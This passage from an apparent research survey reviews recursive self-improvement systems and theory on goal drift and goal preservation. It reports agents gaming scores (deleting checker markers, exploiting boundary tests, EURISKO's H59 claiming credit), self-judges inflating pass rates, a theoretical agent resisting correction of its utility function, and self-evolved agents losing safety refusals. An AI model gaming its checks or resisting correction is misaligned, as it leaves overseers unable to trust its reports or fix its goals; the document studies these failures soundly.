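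Requiring a higher score for every edit isn't a good solution by itself, because it also rejects useful edits. If the agent accepted only scores of 66% or more, the chance that any of the forty worthless edits passed would fall to about 4%, but the edit worth five points would pass only about 2% of the time. Testing each edit on more tasks reduces both kinds of error. With 400 tasks per edit, the standard deviation drops to 2.5 points and the expected false gain to about 5.

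The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show something like this error. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored almost the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the full benchmark wasn't harder for it. Selection probably accounts for much of the best agent's 7.3-point drop, though the agent may also have adapted to the kinds of task among the 50. Most of its gain over the first agent still held on the full benchmark. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench can't be corrected in the same way, because it comes from 200 tasks that were also used for selection.

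### Scoring an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves tasks well may be bad at producing better agents, so even an accurate score can lead the system to choose the wrong parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it rates an agent by combining the results of all its descendants, a measure its designers call clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

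Suppose agent X scores 50% and its three children score 45%, 48% and 47%, while agent Y scores 42% and its children score 52%, 55% and 49%. A system that selects agents by their own scores would build on X. A system that selects them by their descendants' scores would build on Y, because Y's children average 52% and X's average 46.7%.

This measure is closer to the Gödel machine's target theorem, which also accounts for what a change makes possible later. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system given every agent's true value on this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the few descendants it has built and tested. An agent with no children yet has no record, and an agent whose only child scored well by chance will look better than it is.

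Combining the scores of several descendants makes the estimate less dependent on one lucky test. The mail agent's worthless edit, which scored 61%, would have children that score about 50%, and its rating would fall as their results came in. But the owner would have to pay to test all those children, and a single held-out test of the winner would cost less.

### Editing the improving procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that reads an agent's failures and proposes a change stays fixed. Agents do get better at carrying out the proposals, because both the test tasks and the changes involve programming. Getting better at answering customers wouldn't make the mail agent better at editing its own tools.

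*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes and makes changes. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. The archive works as before, and in the main experiments the agents can't change the scoring or how the system picks parents.

On Polyglot, which suits the older system well, the new one did about as well. Its median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The difference was clearer in two other areas. In one, the agent had to predict whether an AI conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the run the robot had to walk forward, but for the final test the agent had to write a reward that made it raise its body as high as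 possible. The median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, not adapted | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

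The first column makes the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand isn't statistically significant in either area. The result is still useful because the hyperagents didn't need a person to adapt the procedure to each new task.

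A further experiment tested whether the improvement procedure had itself improved. It took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics solutions. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero on this task. The transferred meta agents produced much better graders, and another comparison indicated that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent rather than its accompanying task agent. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

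This is better evidence of recursion than the knowledge run in *RSI-Env*, where nobody checked whether the first change had made the second one easier. Here the researchers tested the improver on a new kind of task and compared it with its earlier version. The earlier version could achieve almost nothing, however, which left a lot of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

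### A fixed budget and unseen tasks

An agent can also raise its score by spending more. If the mail agent rewrites its instructions to draft every reply ten times, its replies may get better while the owner's bill grows tenfold. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ruled this out by giving every version the same dollar budget for each task, to cover both the model and the experiments. They work at Weco AI, a company that sells a research agent of this kind.

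AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite if the average private score beats the best so far.

The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. That agent also ran the outer loop, so people had built the improver even though they didn't choose the individual changes. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

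The research agent couldn't see the private grade while it worked, but the system used that grade to choose among the rewrites, so it wasn't a held-out test of them. The best of 99 grades will include some luck, like the best of forty edits. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents on four other benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The final agent matched or beat the company's agent on all four, including one about improving a weather model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. An earlier version, accepted on the 47th step, did better than the final one on two of the four, so a higher grade during the run didn't always mean better performance on other benchmarks.

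They also measured how often the agents gamed a score on a kind of programming task that wasn't in the run. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers checked whether the speedups held up in a real training program. The first agent gamed the score in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the company's agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the company's agent differed by about three. Nobody had selected directly for less gaming. Grading on private data may have favoured honest solutions, but Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible.

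The final agent had learned to switch between several strategies when it got stuck and to keep its prompts short, which left more of the budget for experiments. It also had a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution because of one lucky high score. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that the rule had never changed the agent's choice. The rule was kept because it was in the same version as other changes, and that version scored well. A mail agent's instructions could fill up with useless rules in the same way.

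Srikanth and colleagues also ran an "ignition test" of whether the improved agent was a better improver than the one that had produced it. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the company's agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The new improver seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but they consider three runs too few to tell. The company's agent was already good at the job, unlike the starting agent in *Hyperagents*.

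## When the agent judges itself or its test changes

The acceptance rules in the previous section mostly relied on tests that people had written and the agent couldn't edit, although one agent got round its test by deleting the markers the checker looked for. An agent with no stated objective may have no such test, in which case it has to score its own changes or write a test itself. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO scored its own rules more than forty years ago, and one rule soon reached almost the top score without doing anything useful.

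### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program Lenat had written to explore mathematics without any particular goal. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, rules of thumb such as looking for examples of a new concept. It arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of good ones fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and AM was defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

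Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for arithmetic, so the program would have to improve its heuristics too. He conceived EURISKO in 1976. In it, a heuristic is a record with named slots, like any other concept, and other heuristics can read and rewrite those slots. For example, one heuristic recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a rule called H12 and replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version turned out to be a mistake, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote heuristics against that kind of change.

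Each concept also has a number called its Worth, from 0 to 1000, and EURISKO prefers rules with a higher Worth when other things are equal. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, quickly reached 999. He couldn't see why until he watched it run. Whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

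Johnson tells the same story with small differences, such as concepts in place of conjectures. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have edited any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

### How much of the work was Lenat's

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated battles and derived design rules from the differences between winning and losing fleets. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while most of its human opponents entered around twenty ships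 with one huge gun each. EURISKO's fleet won the American championship in July 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

Some of EURISKO's designs exploited gaps in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that most of these findings were about details of the rules and had little application to real naval design.

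According to Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if EURISKO won in 1983, so Lenat withdrew. In his own paper, Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 contest, so this account relies on what he said later.

Lenat left EURISKO running overnight and went through the results each morning. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. This is his own estimate, but it fits Schmidhuber's objection that the program depended heavily on its user.

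Other details in Lenat's paper also support that objection. Lenat made EURISKO's control code editable so that the program could improve it, but its attempts always led to bugs. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and produced eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. The results are still evidence that a program can write useful rules for itself, but they are much weaker evidence that it could have identified the useful ones without Lenat's morning visits.

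### A fixed test or a moving one

Suppose the mail agent has a checklist of ten items for a good reply, and its replies meet eight of them. If the checklist never changes, the agent may meet all ten after a few weeks, and then an adequate reply and an excellent one will get the same score. Or the agent may find a gap in the wording, as EURISKO did with the crew rule.

If the agent is allowed to rewrite the checklist, it can raise its score from 80% to 100% by deleting the two items it fails, without changing its replies. More subtly, a model asked to list what makes a good reply may describe the replies it already writes, so the new checklist mostly rewards what it already does.

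Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a case of each kind. In the first, by Wang, an agent tried to discover new skills for a robot. The system accepted a change only after it passed replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Accepted changes kept passing these tests, but in 123 rounds the robot never succeeded at the target task. The test for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. New scenes can't expose a fault like this if the same measure scores them. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every accepted skill change.

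In the second case, a self-play study by Zhou, a model's own judge decided whether the model's answers were right, without reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that exactly matched a hidden answer key stayed at 20%, and this happened in all three repetitions. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepted at least 52 that didn't match the key at the start and at least 74 by the end. Exact matching can miss right answers that are worded differently, but if the answers had really been getting better, one would expect at least some rise in matches.

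### Why a second judge may not help

The obvious remedy is to have a different model check the results. Zhou tried judges from other model families, and a strict panel of three, and they also accepted many of the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues work out what happens when two judges share a bias. If the remaining errors average out to zero, the gain that the second judge measures is, on average:

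measured gain = true gain + λ × (bias in the first judge's score now − bias at the start)

Here λ is how strongly the second judge shares the first one's bias. It is 1 if the second judge is the same model used in the same way, and 0 if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's.

Suppose the mail agent's judge gives longer replies higher scores. Over a month the replies get longer, and their score rises by 20 points although they are no more accurate. A second model that shares half of this bias (λ = 0.5) shows a gain of 10 points. The owner might take that as independent confirmation of a real but smaller improvement. A comparison with the bank's refund records, which don't depend on reply length, would show no gain.

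To learn λ, the owner has to compare both judges with something whose errors are unrelated to theirs, such as replies that she or another expert has graded. Knowing which company made the second model isn't enough. Stroganov's blind audit of self-written prompts included no such comparison.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Alex Iacob's team at the University of Cambridge developed the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) with NVIDIA and other partners to let the test become harder without drifting. It is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* explains the method.

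The system searches through many versions of an agent and also improves the evaluator that scores them. The search runs in phases, and the evaluator stays the same within each phase so that scores are comparable. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator may replace the old one only if it does better on trusted examples whose correct scores are known. After a replacement, the system discards the old evaluator's scores because they aren't fairly comparable with the new ones.

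In the shop, the trusted examples could be 50 old replies that the owner has graded herself. If the current judge matches her grades on 40 of them and a new judge matches on 44, the new judge replaces the current one. More lenient grading of the agent isn't enough for a new judge to be chosen, because the owner's grades don't change.

But fifty examples are too few to choose reliably among many judges. If the agent wrote forty new judges that were all truly 80% accurate, the best of them would match her grades on about 91% of the fifty by luck, just as the best of forty useless edits looked like an improvement. Her grades also cover only the kinds of message among the fifty, so a judge could match them on refunds and still misgrade messages about spare parts.

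Iacob's team tested the method on writing and reviewing scientific papers, and on writing and grading math olympiad proofs. A panel of AI judges accepted papers from the co-evolved writers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as papers from earlier self-improving agents. The co-evolved graders were 9% more accurate on examples with known answers. In one experiment, an open model did much of the search for better reviewers. The results approached those of the more expensive model alone, and the search cost about a thirteenth as much in tokens, the units of text that models process. The team describes the work as preliminary.

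The result for the graders is stronger because it uses known answers. Panels that included the system's own evolved reviewer or grader scored the writers and provers. Chen and colleagues point out that the evolved prover loses its advantage when the panel leaves out that grader, scoring 4.03 against 4.08 for a system designed by people. The trusted examples directly anchor only the evaluator, not the papers and proofs it scores.

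### Improvement without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the self-improvement loop, so there is no need to choose between a fixed test and a changing one. In its method, ELITE ("explore then integrate"), the model's weights stay fixed and the agent changes only its own code.

In each of ten rounds, the model reads the agent's current code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal describes a specific limitation, a way to fix it and the conditions for a complete repair. The system applies each proposal to a separate copy of the same parent agent and drops any copy that fails basic checks, such as whether the code compiles and its tools load.

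The model then compares the remaining copies, looking for changes that work well together, duplicate each other, conflict, are incomplete or add needless complexity. It usually picks one to three copies, reads their code in full and combines their best compatible ideas into a single new agent. If the new agent passes stricter checks, including short trial runs of its main steps, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

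In one round, for example, one copy could report that a command had failed but got stuck on long output, while another could read all the output but couldn't report the failure. The combined agent returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems chose among agents by their scores on 60 tasks from the software problem set SWE-bench Pro. None of the methods used the other two tests, which had 50 tasks each.

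| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the copy with the best score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the basic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The SWE-bench Pro column overstates the performance of the two older systems, because they chose their agents on those same 60 tasks. Their scores barely changed on the other two tests, while ELITE solved about five more tasks out of 50 on one and about three more on the other. ELITE took about 5 hours and $8 per run, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The fifth row is a single run, but it fits the same pattern, with the best result on the tasks used for selection and a loss on Polyglot.

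These are good results for a method that never sees a task score, but the starting agent was easy to improve. In one run, Ren and colleagues later tested the first seven copies that led to an accepted agent. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, although each contained only one focused change to the same starting agent, which scored 60%. The seventh scored 3.3%. Either the starting agent had faults that many different changes could ease, or its score was low by chance. The combined agent scored 81.7%, and the remaining rounds added only 5 points, with two declines.

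### The standard of good code that remains

ELITE is "evaluation-free" in that it uses no task scores, but it still relies on judgments about what is better. The researchers instruct the model to choose the copies with the "strongest behavioral mechanisms" and to reject ideas that are redundant, speculative or incomplete. They also ask for a few changes that support each other and a main procedure that doesn't call the model repeatedly. The researchers chose these preferences, but what counts as strong or speculative depends on what the model learned about programming in training.

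The basic checks are also part of the standard, and they work like the minimal criterion in novelty search. Without them, the final agent scored below the first agent on all three tests.

Checks like these aren't enough by themselves. Under a similar rule in *RSI-Env*, GPT-5.6 Sol made an agent worse on all four tests. ELITE had an advantage because its instructions made clear that the system was a coding agent. The first agent could only overwrite whole files and didn't report failed commands, which almost any programmer would see as faults.

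The mail agent has some faults of that kind. If its order-lookup tool hides errors, a model reading the code could fix the tool without a score from the owner. Reading the code wouldn't help the model decide whether replies should be shorter, or whether a loyal customer should get a refund after the deadline. It can draw on the great deal that programmers have written about good code, but nobody has written down how this owner likes to treat her customers.

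The method may also work less well once the obvious faults are gone. Ren and colleagues expect later problems to depend more on how an agent behaves during a task, which is harder to see in its code. They tested only coding agents.

### What a claim of recursive improvement must show

A better final agent doesn't prove that the improvement process itself has improved. Chen and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers that mention recursive self-improvement and read 114 that ran an improvement loop and reported its results. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The field is very new, and more than half of the papers the search found had appeared since 1 September 2026. The table gives the main evidence each claim needs and how many of the 90 studies report it.

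| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Test tasks that played no part in any choice | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Independent scores at successive points in the run | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two complete runs with independent scores | 20 of 90 |
| The improver has become better | An earlier and a later improver, with identical starting points and equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
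| The improver's gains keep growing | A series of such comparisons | not counted |

The first claim also requires a grader independent of the judge that guided the changes. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed outside reference for these changes.

The true figure for the first claim is probably lower than the table suggests. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a person then independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases. In this sample, 45% of the studies that called their own system recursive self-improvement had tested it on tasks that hadn't been used to make any choice, compared with 60% in the table. The share with at least two complete, independently scored runs was 14%, compared with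 22% in the table. But Chen and colleagues count only what a paper reports, so they may have missed tests that researchers ran but didn't describe.

The number of changes a system accepts is poor evidence for any of these claims. Suppose the mail agent tries forty useless edits one after another and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on:

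1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41 ≈ 3.3

The agent would keep about three useless edits, or an expected 4.2 with 99 attempts. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, so the count alone is weak evidence of whether they helped.

The claim that an improver has become better is the hardest to support, because the improver and the agent it works on change together. When the mail agent went from one repair a night to two, its new review instructions may have been better, or the shop may have started selling hedge trimmers that month, which brought in a batch of easily found faults. Watching the agent for another month wouldn't show which explanation is right.

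To find out, the owner would have to give the old and new review procedures each a copy of the same notes and tools and the same four hours, then test both results on the same fresh messages. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some comparison, and 22 of those favour the new method. But most make a different comparison, such as between a full run in which the improver can change and one in which it can't.

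MetaRSI, one of the four that made the right comparison, improved two copies of the same system on equal budgets, one with the original improver and one with the updated version. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In STOP, another of the four, the updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models, so the result of even a well-designed comparison may hold only for the model it used.

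The transfer test in *Hyperagents* doesn't meet this standard because it moved both the evolved task agent and the evolved meta agent to the new problem. The separate comparison that favoured the meta agent still counts, but it didn't test two improvers on exactly the same starting agent.

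## How self-modification can change what an agent pursues

The owner can test old and new versions of the mail agent by the same standard, but the agent itself may not keep that standard. If it rewrites its instructions tonight, tomorrow's version will follow the new wording when it chooses its next change. Over a few months, this can lead to drift, a gradual and unintended change that leaves the agent working towards something neither its owner nor its first version would have chosen.

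Experiments have found goal drift in today's agents, although some theorists expect a capable agent to prevent it because the agent would recognize the threat to its current goal.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals, unless somebody counteracts these tendencies. He calls them drives, but the argument requires only that the agent choose actions by how well they serve some goal, not that it have instincts or feelings. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he works through the argument using a chess-playing robot.

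A faster algorithm would help a chess-playing robot in every later game, so improving itself is worth more than any single good move. But if the robot rewrites its software and ends up slightly preferring draughts, it will play less chess for the rest of its existence. That is a terrible result by its present goal, so it has reason to study itself carefully before changing anything and to keep its goal unchanged.

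Designers may leave an agent's goal implicit in complicated code instead of stating it. Omohundro argues that a system that can foresee its later versions making further changes has reason to work out what the goal is and write it down clearly, so that those versions will pursue it too. He expects the result to be a utility function, relying on the argument about exploitable preferences that Shah disputes.

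He allows three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. It could take up so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. An agent could also gain by letting an opponent see it change its goal. For example, if a supplier saw that the mail agent now valued punishing cheating, even at a cost to the shop, the supplier might not cheat.

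Omohundro also thinks forbidding self-improvement is hopeless, because a capable system would look for a way around the ban. He argues from what would serve an agent's goal and reports no experiment. Like Turner's theorems about power, his argument doesn't show whether training produces agents that reason this way.

### Salib's reply

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts that an agent would want to protect its goal and concludes that it may therefore refuse to improve itself. He argues that a more capable successor threatens an AI system for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens people.

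Suppose a system that makes paper clips builds a stronger system. If it gives the new system a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for resources. Copying its own goal may not prevent this, because the two will still be rivals if each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself.

The first system could instead retrain itself, or have both systems share one reward. Salib thinks this would also fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. In one experiment he cites, an agent was rewarded for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

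The paper clip system may similarly have learned to value bending metal. A retrained version might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. It would make more clips but fail at the first system's actual goal of bending metal. The first system can't easily prevent this by copying its goal into the new version, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret.

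Salib then considers the order in which AI systems will gain three abilities. He thinks recognising this danger is easiest, improving AI is harder, and making a successor share one's goals is hardest. If so, a system able to improve itself would already see the risk and would wait until it could make a successor share its goals. He predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

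### When a risky improvement is worth making

Both arguments assume an agent that values its present goal and plans ahead. They differ on how likely the agent is to lose that goal by improving itself, and on how much it could gain from the improvement.

Suppose half of the mail agent's 200 daily messages are difficult, and it gets 80 of those 100 right. A change would raise this to 95, but with probability p the new version will pursue something else and get none right. Judged by correct replies, the change is worth making if:

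(1 − p) × 95 > 80

That holds when p is below about 16%. The agent would need to be fairly sure of its successor, which supports Salib's position if he is right about how hard it is to be that sure.

The result is different if the agent or its owner can undo the change. Over 100 days, the current version would get 8,000 difficult messages right. If somebody notices a bad change after one day and restores the old version, the agent still gets 99 × 80 = 7,920 right, so the change is worth trying even if p is 94%. The mail agent is in this situation when it edits a note. Salib is mostly concerned with a successor strong enough to stop anybody from restoring the old version.

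His argument is also strongest for changes to the weights, because it depends on training giving the successor new goals. When the mail agent edits its harness, no such training occurs, and the same model with the same dispositions reads the new instructions. Harness changes can still be unsafe, as the experiments below show.

The agents in earlier sections are weak evidence about whether concern for its goals would stop an agent from modifying itself. The agent in *RSI-Env* retrained its own weights after researchers told it to improve, and nothing in the results suggests that it held back for this reason. But it may have followed the instruction without weighing the risk at all. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the danger a stronger successor poses to an AI, but a model that can explain a risk won't necessarily act on it.

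### Which self does the judging?

Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, the agent chooses an action in the world, such as sending a reply, and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and the utility function determines the policy.

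"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome with the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and predicts the future as if it will keep following its current policy. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would do.

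Suppose the mail agent's goal is to answer difficult messages correctly, and it can replace this with a goal that rates every outcome as perfect. If it keeps its original goal, it will answer 80 of the next 100 messages correctly. If it switches, it will stop trying and answer none correctly, but it will then score the result as 100.

| Agent | Predicted value of keeping the goal | Predicted value of switching | Choice |
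|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | Either |
| Realistic | 80 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent doesn't realise that switching will affect its work, so it expects 80 correct replies either way. It is therefore indifferent to switching and could ruin itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by adopting a utility function that returns 1 for everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. For a realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy π₁, they prove that at every later step t:

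Q₁(history, choice of πₜ) = Q₁(history, choice of π₁)

Q₁ is the total future utility that the agent expects from a choice, measured by its first utility function. Later policies may differ from the first one, but their choices are never worse by this measure. The proof goes one step at a time. If the current policy is the best possible, and a successor would do worse than the original policy in even one situation that might come up next, then handing over to the original policy would be worth more, so the current policy won't choose that successor.

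*Model-based Utility Functions (2011)* contains an earlier version of this result, for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result also covers an agent that breaks ties at random.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must plan perfectly and know what each modification will do, its utility function must not reward or punish modification as such, and modifications must not directly affect the outside world. The result also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic mail agent that values a checklist score would keep valuing that score but might still edit the checklist, much as an agent in an earlier section removed the markers its checker looked for.

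An agent that protects its goal can also cause problems. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. An agent meant to replace its utility function as it learns what people want has reason to stop learning, because its future self would pursue something it doesn't value now. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

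### Small errors that grow

The guarantee also depends on the agent never making a poor choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. They study an agent that may fall short of the best possible plan by up to ε when it starts, measured in total future utility. As in Turner's measure of power, γ sets how much later utility counts, and the agent can earn at most 1 unit per step. After self-modifying for some time, the most it can lose from step t onwards is, on average:

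loss at step t ≤ the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

The second term is the most the agent could ever earn. The first term grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, so it stays within the agent's allowed error ε as long as δ is no more than ε/γ^(t−1).

Suppose each step is one night, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The agent can earn at most 10 units, so it starts within 1% of the maximum. The possible loss is 0.1 units on the first night, 0.29 on the 11th and 2.4 on the 31st, and it reaches the full 10 by the 45th. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% error, this takes about 460 nights. An agent that cares less about the distant future can therefore go wrong sooner.

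Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If the agent plans perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it may lose up to 0.2 units of utility with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The loss doesn't grow with time, because the agent never chooses a successor that looks worse according to its slightly wrong utility function. The same holds if its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong.

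These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that ordinary agents will deteriorate like this, and their model leaves out people who could correct the agent. The exponential formula applies to an agent that is checked only once, at the start. If someone could establish on the 30th night that the agent was again within ε of the best plan, the possible loss at that point would be back to ε.

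### Which goal would the mail agent protect?

All these arguments assume the agent starts with a goal. When the owner hasn't stated one, some criterion still ranks the agent's changes, but the agent may not value that criterion. For example, an acceptance rule can reject every slow reply without giving the agent any reason to defend speed. Omohundro's argument applies only if the agent itself compares possible futures by some standard and would judge its own modifications by the same standard.

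Many agents may not try to preserve their goals. Salib writes that an agent unaware of any goal "knows of no dimension along which to improve itself", which fits GPT-4o's long run of nearly empty rewrites in Stroganov's experiment. Such an agent wouldn't try to preserve a goal or notice if it lost one.

A more capable agent might follow Omohundro's advice and try to infer its goal. The mail agent could see from its records that it tends to keep habits that were followed by a thank-you, and write "earn thanks from customers" at the top of its instructions. If it then protected that sentence from changes, it would turn a guess into a fixed goal. In the spring, the owner might discover what she really wanted and find that the agent treats her correction as damage to its goal.

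The agent would be safer if it aimed at whatever its owner turns out to want, as in the assistance games described earlier. Learning that she prefers accuracy to speed would then change the agent's beliefs about her but not its goal. A realistic agent with such a goal would have reason to keep learning. But somebody has to build that goal into the agent, and the instruction "make yourself better" doesn't specify it.

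### Four routes to a changed agent

Current agents mostly don't evaluate their modifications the way the agents in these theorems do. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested current agents for "misevolution", their term for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

One study compared models before and after they trained on programming, planning or computer-use tasks they had generated themselves. On tests with harmful requests, every model that trained on its own data became less safe, although that data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that were trained for 200 steps and tested every ten. A computer-use agent that had once avoided phishing websites began to click on them.

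In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and recorded strategies in its memory. Its weights didn't change, but the share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Repeating the test with equally long but irrelevant notes would help show whether the strategies weakened its refusals or the extra text did.

To test tools, researchers had agents write a program for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. A program that unpacks files, for example, might later receive an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 cases, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The researchers also created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only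 7.3% of the samples.

In one experiment, a search procedure spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's workflow, the steps it uses to solve programming problems. In the winning design, the agent wrote three answers and combined them. On harmful requests, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

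Shao and colleagues then added a sentence or two telling the agent, for example, to treat its memories as references, not rules. The table shows how often the agents refused.

| Route | Before | After | After, with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, harmful code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, harmful code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools, hidden malicious code | no comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

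Extra safety training after the model route also helped only a little, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

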